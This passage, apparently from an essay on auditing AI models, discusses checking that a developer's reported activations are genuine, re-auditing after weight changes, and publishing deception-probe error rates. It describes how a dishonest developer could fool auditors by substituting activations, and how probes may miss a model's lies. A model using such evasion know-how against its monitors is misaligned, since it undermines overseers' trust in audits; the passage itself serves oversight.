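Even a perfect match would confirm only the probabilities. A dishonest developer could return the correct probabilities with activations from another model or input. The auditor can check the final layer, because one fixed matrix should turn its activations into logits for every input. Checking the middle layers requires running the rest of the network from their activations, which the auditor could do on site or inside an enclave. The map offers a weaker check. If it usually matches activations to the right prompts but fails on the most sensitive ones, the developer may have substituted other activations,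 or the map may be inaccurate for those prompts.

**The audit continues after an update.** Brundage and colleagues argue that a finding should expire when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. For a mapped audit, this includes any change to the target's weights. The developer should announce each change and rerun the test prompts, and the auditor should refit the map if its accuracy has fallen. After a serious incident, the developer should also keep the model runnable, under whatever security is necessary, so that investigators can replay what happened.

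**The auditor can publish the error rates.** Readers can't interpret "the probe found no deception" unless they know how many known lies the probe missed, which layers it examined and whether the auditor chose the inputs. A developer may have good reasons to withhold prompts, activations and the map itself, but these facts don't reveal how to copy the model, so the developer's right to redact shouldn't cover them.
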